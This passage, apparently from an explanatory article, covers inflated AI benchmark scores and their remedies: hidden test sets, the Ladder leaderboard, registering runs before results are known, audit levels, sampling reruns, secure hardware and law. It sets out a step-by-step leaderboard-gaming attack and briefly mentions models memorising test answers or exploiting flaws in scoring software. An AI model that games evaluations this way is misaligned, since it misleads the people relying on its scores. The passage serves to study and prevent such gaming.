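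Some of these faults raise scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even if they solved every sound one, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Memory or a lucky guess could explain some of those passes. In other cases, the tests accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

OpenAI made both decisions while its own models were in the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, because a contaminated test can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. The evidence for this motive is weak, since OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised the answers, and the company later retracted its recommendation. But rivals can't fully check OpenAI's judgement. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra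 (2026) complains that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. With that information, anyone could have recalculated every model's score on the sound tasks and seen whether the ranking changed.

### Hidden questions and what each score gives away

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks into training data, but the organiser must be trusted not to pass the questions on. If a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question during the test and must also be trusted not to keep them. An organiser can detect a leak by adding a few distinctive made-up items to the test and checking whether later models recognise them.

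Even a developer that never sees the answers can learn about them from its scores. If the organiser reports exact scores, the developer can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack for a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%, which are right slightly more often than chance.
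3. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

On a test with 4,000 hidden answers, someone who knows nothing about the subject can score about 57% by using 400 random submissions. The same method would score 50% on new questions.

Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. The site shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, four submissions might go like this:

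| Submission | Result on the hidden questions | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.8 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |

The developer can't tell that its second attempt was slightly better than its first, so it can't build on the difference. For k submissions and n hidden questions, the worst-case errors grow roughly as follows:

ordinary leaderboard: √(k/n)

Ladder: (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

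With 4,000 questions, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.1. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can remove the error entirely.

The Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, the rankings hardly changed. That contest had seen little overfitting, however, so it could not test whether the method stops an attack. The evidence for that comes from simulated attacks. On an AI leaderboard, the Ladder would also hide real gains smaller than the margin, though differences that small are often due to luck.

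A developer with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a developer with 20 accounts makes the organiser write about 20 times as many. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the rule to each place in the ranking instead of each entrant. The Ladder does not protect against leaked questions.

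### Does secrecy make developers train more broadly?

Hidden questions could also change what developers work on. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models an organiser that knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public. If the organiser publishes a fixed list, the developer trains for that list and ignores other tasks. If it instead draws a task at random and in secret, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. A developer that overestimates how much the organiser knows will then get better at tasks the organiser doesn't know about.

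The result depends on that belief. A developer that correctly guesses the organiser's narrow list will train for it, even if the list is secret. The bound is also loose. With scores between 0 and 1, if the developer's beliefs differ from the public's needs by 10%, the theorem guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 0.4.

Secrecy wears off with use. In the model, leakage after t rounds with k tasks each grows with

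kt / (kt + number of possible tasks)

With 400 possible tasks, ten rounds of four tasks give a value of 9%, and ten rounds of 32 tasks give 44%. Using 32 tasks makes each round's score almost three times as precise, so the organiser has to choose between more accurate scores now and less leakage later. The developer is learning which kinds of task to expect, so new questions of the same kind don't solve this. The organiser has to add kinds of task it had neglected, for example by following up users' complaints. In simulations with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the harm grew steadily when the organiser never did this and eventually shrank when it did.

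Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to test whether hidden tests bring scores closer to users' satisfaction. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on ten and widened on three. One of the three was a clinical test that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its hidden version gave more weight to reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at, so scores rose while users were no better off. When the hidden questions required the same mix of skills as the public ones, no benchmark moved consistently in one direction. The researchers set these mixes by hand, so the count of three can't be applied to real benchmarks, but the result gives organisers a reason to check that a hidden set tests the same skills as the public set it replaces.

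They also simulated an evaluator that sells extra submissions and early access. In two runs with language models making the decisions, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on market concentration in these runs was the opposite of the effect in 30 simpler runs. This is far too little evidence to say how much an evaluator's independence matters.

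Keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tests were public, whereas the errors that Epoch AI later found in FrontierMath were mostly in questions that few people could see. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting a second independent group inspect the hidden set, and by publishing each set, with every model's answers, once a new one replaces it.

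### Registering runs before the results are known

A disclosure rule can deal with selective reporting, which hidden questions don't prevent. Before a run, the developer would register the exact model version, the agent software, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the hardware. Afterwards, the register would show either a result or the reason there is none. A reader who sees that the developer tried ten variants can allow for the luck in the best score.

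The rule works only where the organiser controls the test, as with a hidden test or an arena, and can refuse unregistered entries. On a public benchmark, a developer can try 20 settings in private and then register the one that scored best. Registration would also complement the self-ranking method of Hays and colleagues, which removes the advantage of submitting clones but does not show how many versions a company tried.

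Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard also come with an audit trail for the benchmark itself. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the organiser did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part. He wants the same for companies' internal tests. OpenAI, for instance, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its Expert-SWE test without disclosing what the test contains or how it was checked.

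A record helps only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), written for hardware benchmarks, attaches the hash of the underlying record to each published number. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, prompt and software in advance, so that others can detect later changes. A benchmark organiser could do the same. But a hash can't show that the original record was true, so a company could still make up a result and publish its hash.

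### What an auditor has to see

Someone from outside therefore has to compare the records with what actually happened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how independent auditors could check AI companies' claims about safety and security. An auditor of benchmark scores would need much of the same access:

- A fixed version of the model, or its weights, lets the auditor rerun the test and compare the tested model with the one on sale.
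- Complete logs show the settings, the number of attempts and whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring software.
- Access to the training data lets the auditor search for test questions, including reworded ones.
- A list of all runs, published or not, shows whether the company picked the best.

The list of runs is the hardest item to verify. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power to uncover secret training runs. But a benchmark run needs so little computing power compared with training that it could easily go unnoticed among a company's ordinary work. Interviews, whistleblower protection and random samples of the logs are more promising ways to find one.

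Companies worry about leaks, but an auditor can often check a claim without taking the company's data away. For example, it can search the training data on the company's premises and leave with only the number of matches. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

They distinguish four levels of assurance:

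| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an online service, some documents | Glaring gaps between claims and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Deeper access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
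| 3 | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A published score needs at least the second level, at which the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, because the first relies largely on the company's word. The first level was the highest anyone had reached when the paper appeared in January 2026, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report was among the first examples. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

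### How many results to rerun

An auditor rarely has time to repeat every test. If a share p of a company's results is inflated and the auditor reruns n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10% inflated, 30 reruns find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Rarer inflation takes many more.

| Share of results inflated | Reruns for a 95% chance of finding one |
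|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes a large number of results. If a company has published 50 and exaggerated one, rerunning ten at random gives a 20% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to rerun 48 to exceed 95%. Random sampling therefore works well only when a company exaggerates often. Since a company that exaggerates once will probably do so where it matters most, the auditor should always rerun the headline scores and choose only the rest at random. The company must not learn the random selection in advance.

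These figures also assume that a rerun always exposes an inflated score. If it does so only 60% of the time, 30 reruns have an 84% chance of exposing at least one of the 10% of scores that are inflated. A model trained on the answers will score well again on the same questions, so the auditor has to use new questions or search the training data. Honest scores can also fall on a rerun by chance. If the auditor questions every score that falls by more than two standard errors, there is about an even chance that at least one of 30 honest results will look inflated. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces that chance to 4%.

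A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Suppose a company keeps its gain if it escapes detection, but loses the gain and pays a fine if it is caught. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating loses money on average once the fine exceeds four times the gain.

### Who pays, and what the auditor may publish

Charities and AI companies now pay for most outside assessments. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to go easy on them, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. Alternatives include payment by insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. The paper doesn't recommend any of them yet, because it lacks evidence about which works best.

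Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the company for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want public registers of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, standard contracts, and a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand, but the proposals to supervise auditors would bind those organisations too.

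Under their plan, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. This goes further than METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which let Anthropic decide what non-public evidence to remove. Secrecy is harder to justify for a benchmark score, because the auditor could publish the settings, the number of runs and the repeated score without revealing how the company built the model.

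### Proving which model produced a score

Secure hardware could replace some of the trust in auditors. Modern processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a test in four steps:

1. The developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed area, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring software.
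2. The software runs the test. Neither side sees the other's files.
3. The processor signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and a public log stores it.
4. When customers later use the model in such an environment, they receive a signed statement that it is the version that earned the score.

The last step would have immediately exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar guarantees into AI chips.

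The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on a similar machine without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. Running the model in the sealed area therefore cost about 48 times as much as usual. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares ordinary processors outside the sealed area with the graphics processor.) The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the full version, so the certificate would apply to a weaker model than the one on sale. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in security to cut the cost to about five times the normal one.

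Secure hardware requires everyone to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. Purely mathematical proofs don't require that trust, but they are orders of magnitude slower. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried mutually private tests on secure graphics processors, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

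A valid certificate proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. It can't show that the model never trained on the questions, that the test was good, or that the developer didn't try 30 other versions first. It would be most useful together with a hidden test and a register of all runs.

### What the law adds

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

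The Commission has these powers to enforce the duties in the Act, which do not include honest advertising. A company doesn't break the Act merely by exaggerating a score in a launch announcement, but it risks a fine for supplying misleading information if it gives the Commission the same false figure in reply to a formal request. The voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further on outside checks. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign it must undergo independent evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor. When their paper appeared, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

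Consumer law covers advertising claims about performance. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, which expressly include test results. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have evidence for specific performance claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text.

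Inflated benchmark scores are usually harder cases than that. A score of 83% may be accurate for the company's own agent software but still mislead a buyer who will use different software. Whether the advertisement is deceptive depends on what the company disclosed and what an ordinary reader would understand. Meta disclosed in its announcement that the arena score came from an experimental version of Llama 4, which would help its defence.

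Investors may have a claim if a company's false or misleading statement about an important fact affected a sale of shares. Under the main American antifraud rule, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. They don't have to prove either if the statement was in the documents for a public share offering. In both situations, they would have to convince a court that a few benchmark points mattered to a reasonable investor. Registered settings and complete logs would make all of these cases easier to decide and would also protect a company that had reported honestly.

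### Do strict rules favour large developers?

A leading company can easily afford a $500,000 audit, but it could use up a start-up's entire testing budget. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small firms might abandon a product rather than have it audited. They would limit audits to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and ask only the most advanced companies for the second level of audit. A date-based limit like this covers few systems if progress slows, and it may never cover a narrow model with dangerous abilities.

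A benchmark organiser can spare small entrants most of the cost by running the tests itself, rerunning only a random sample and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Train-before-test would be harder to make affordable because someone has to pay to fine-tune every model, whereas filling in a register costs almost nothing.

A lack of rules also favours large developers, as Meta's private testing on Arena and OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath problems show. A cap on private variants or a ban on exclusive access would not hurt small companies, which can rarely afford either advantage.
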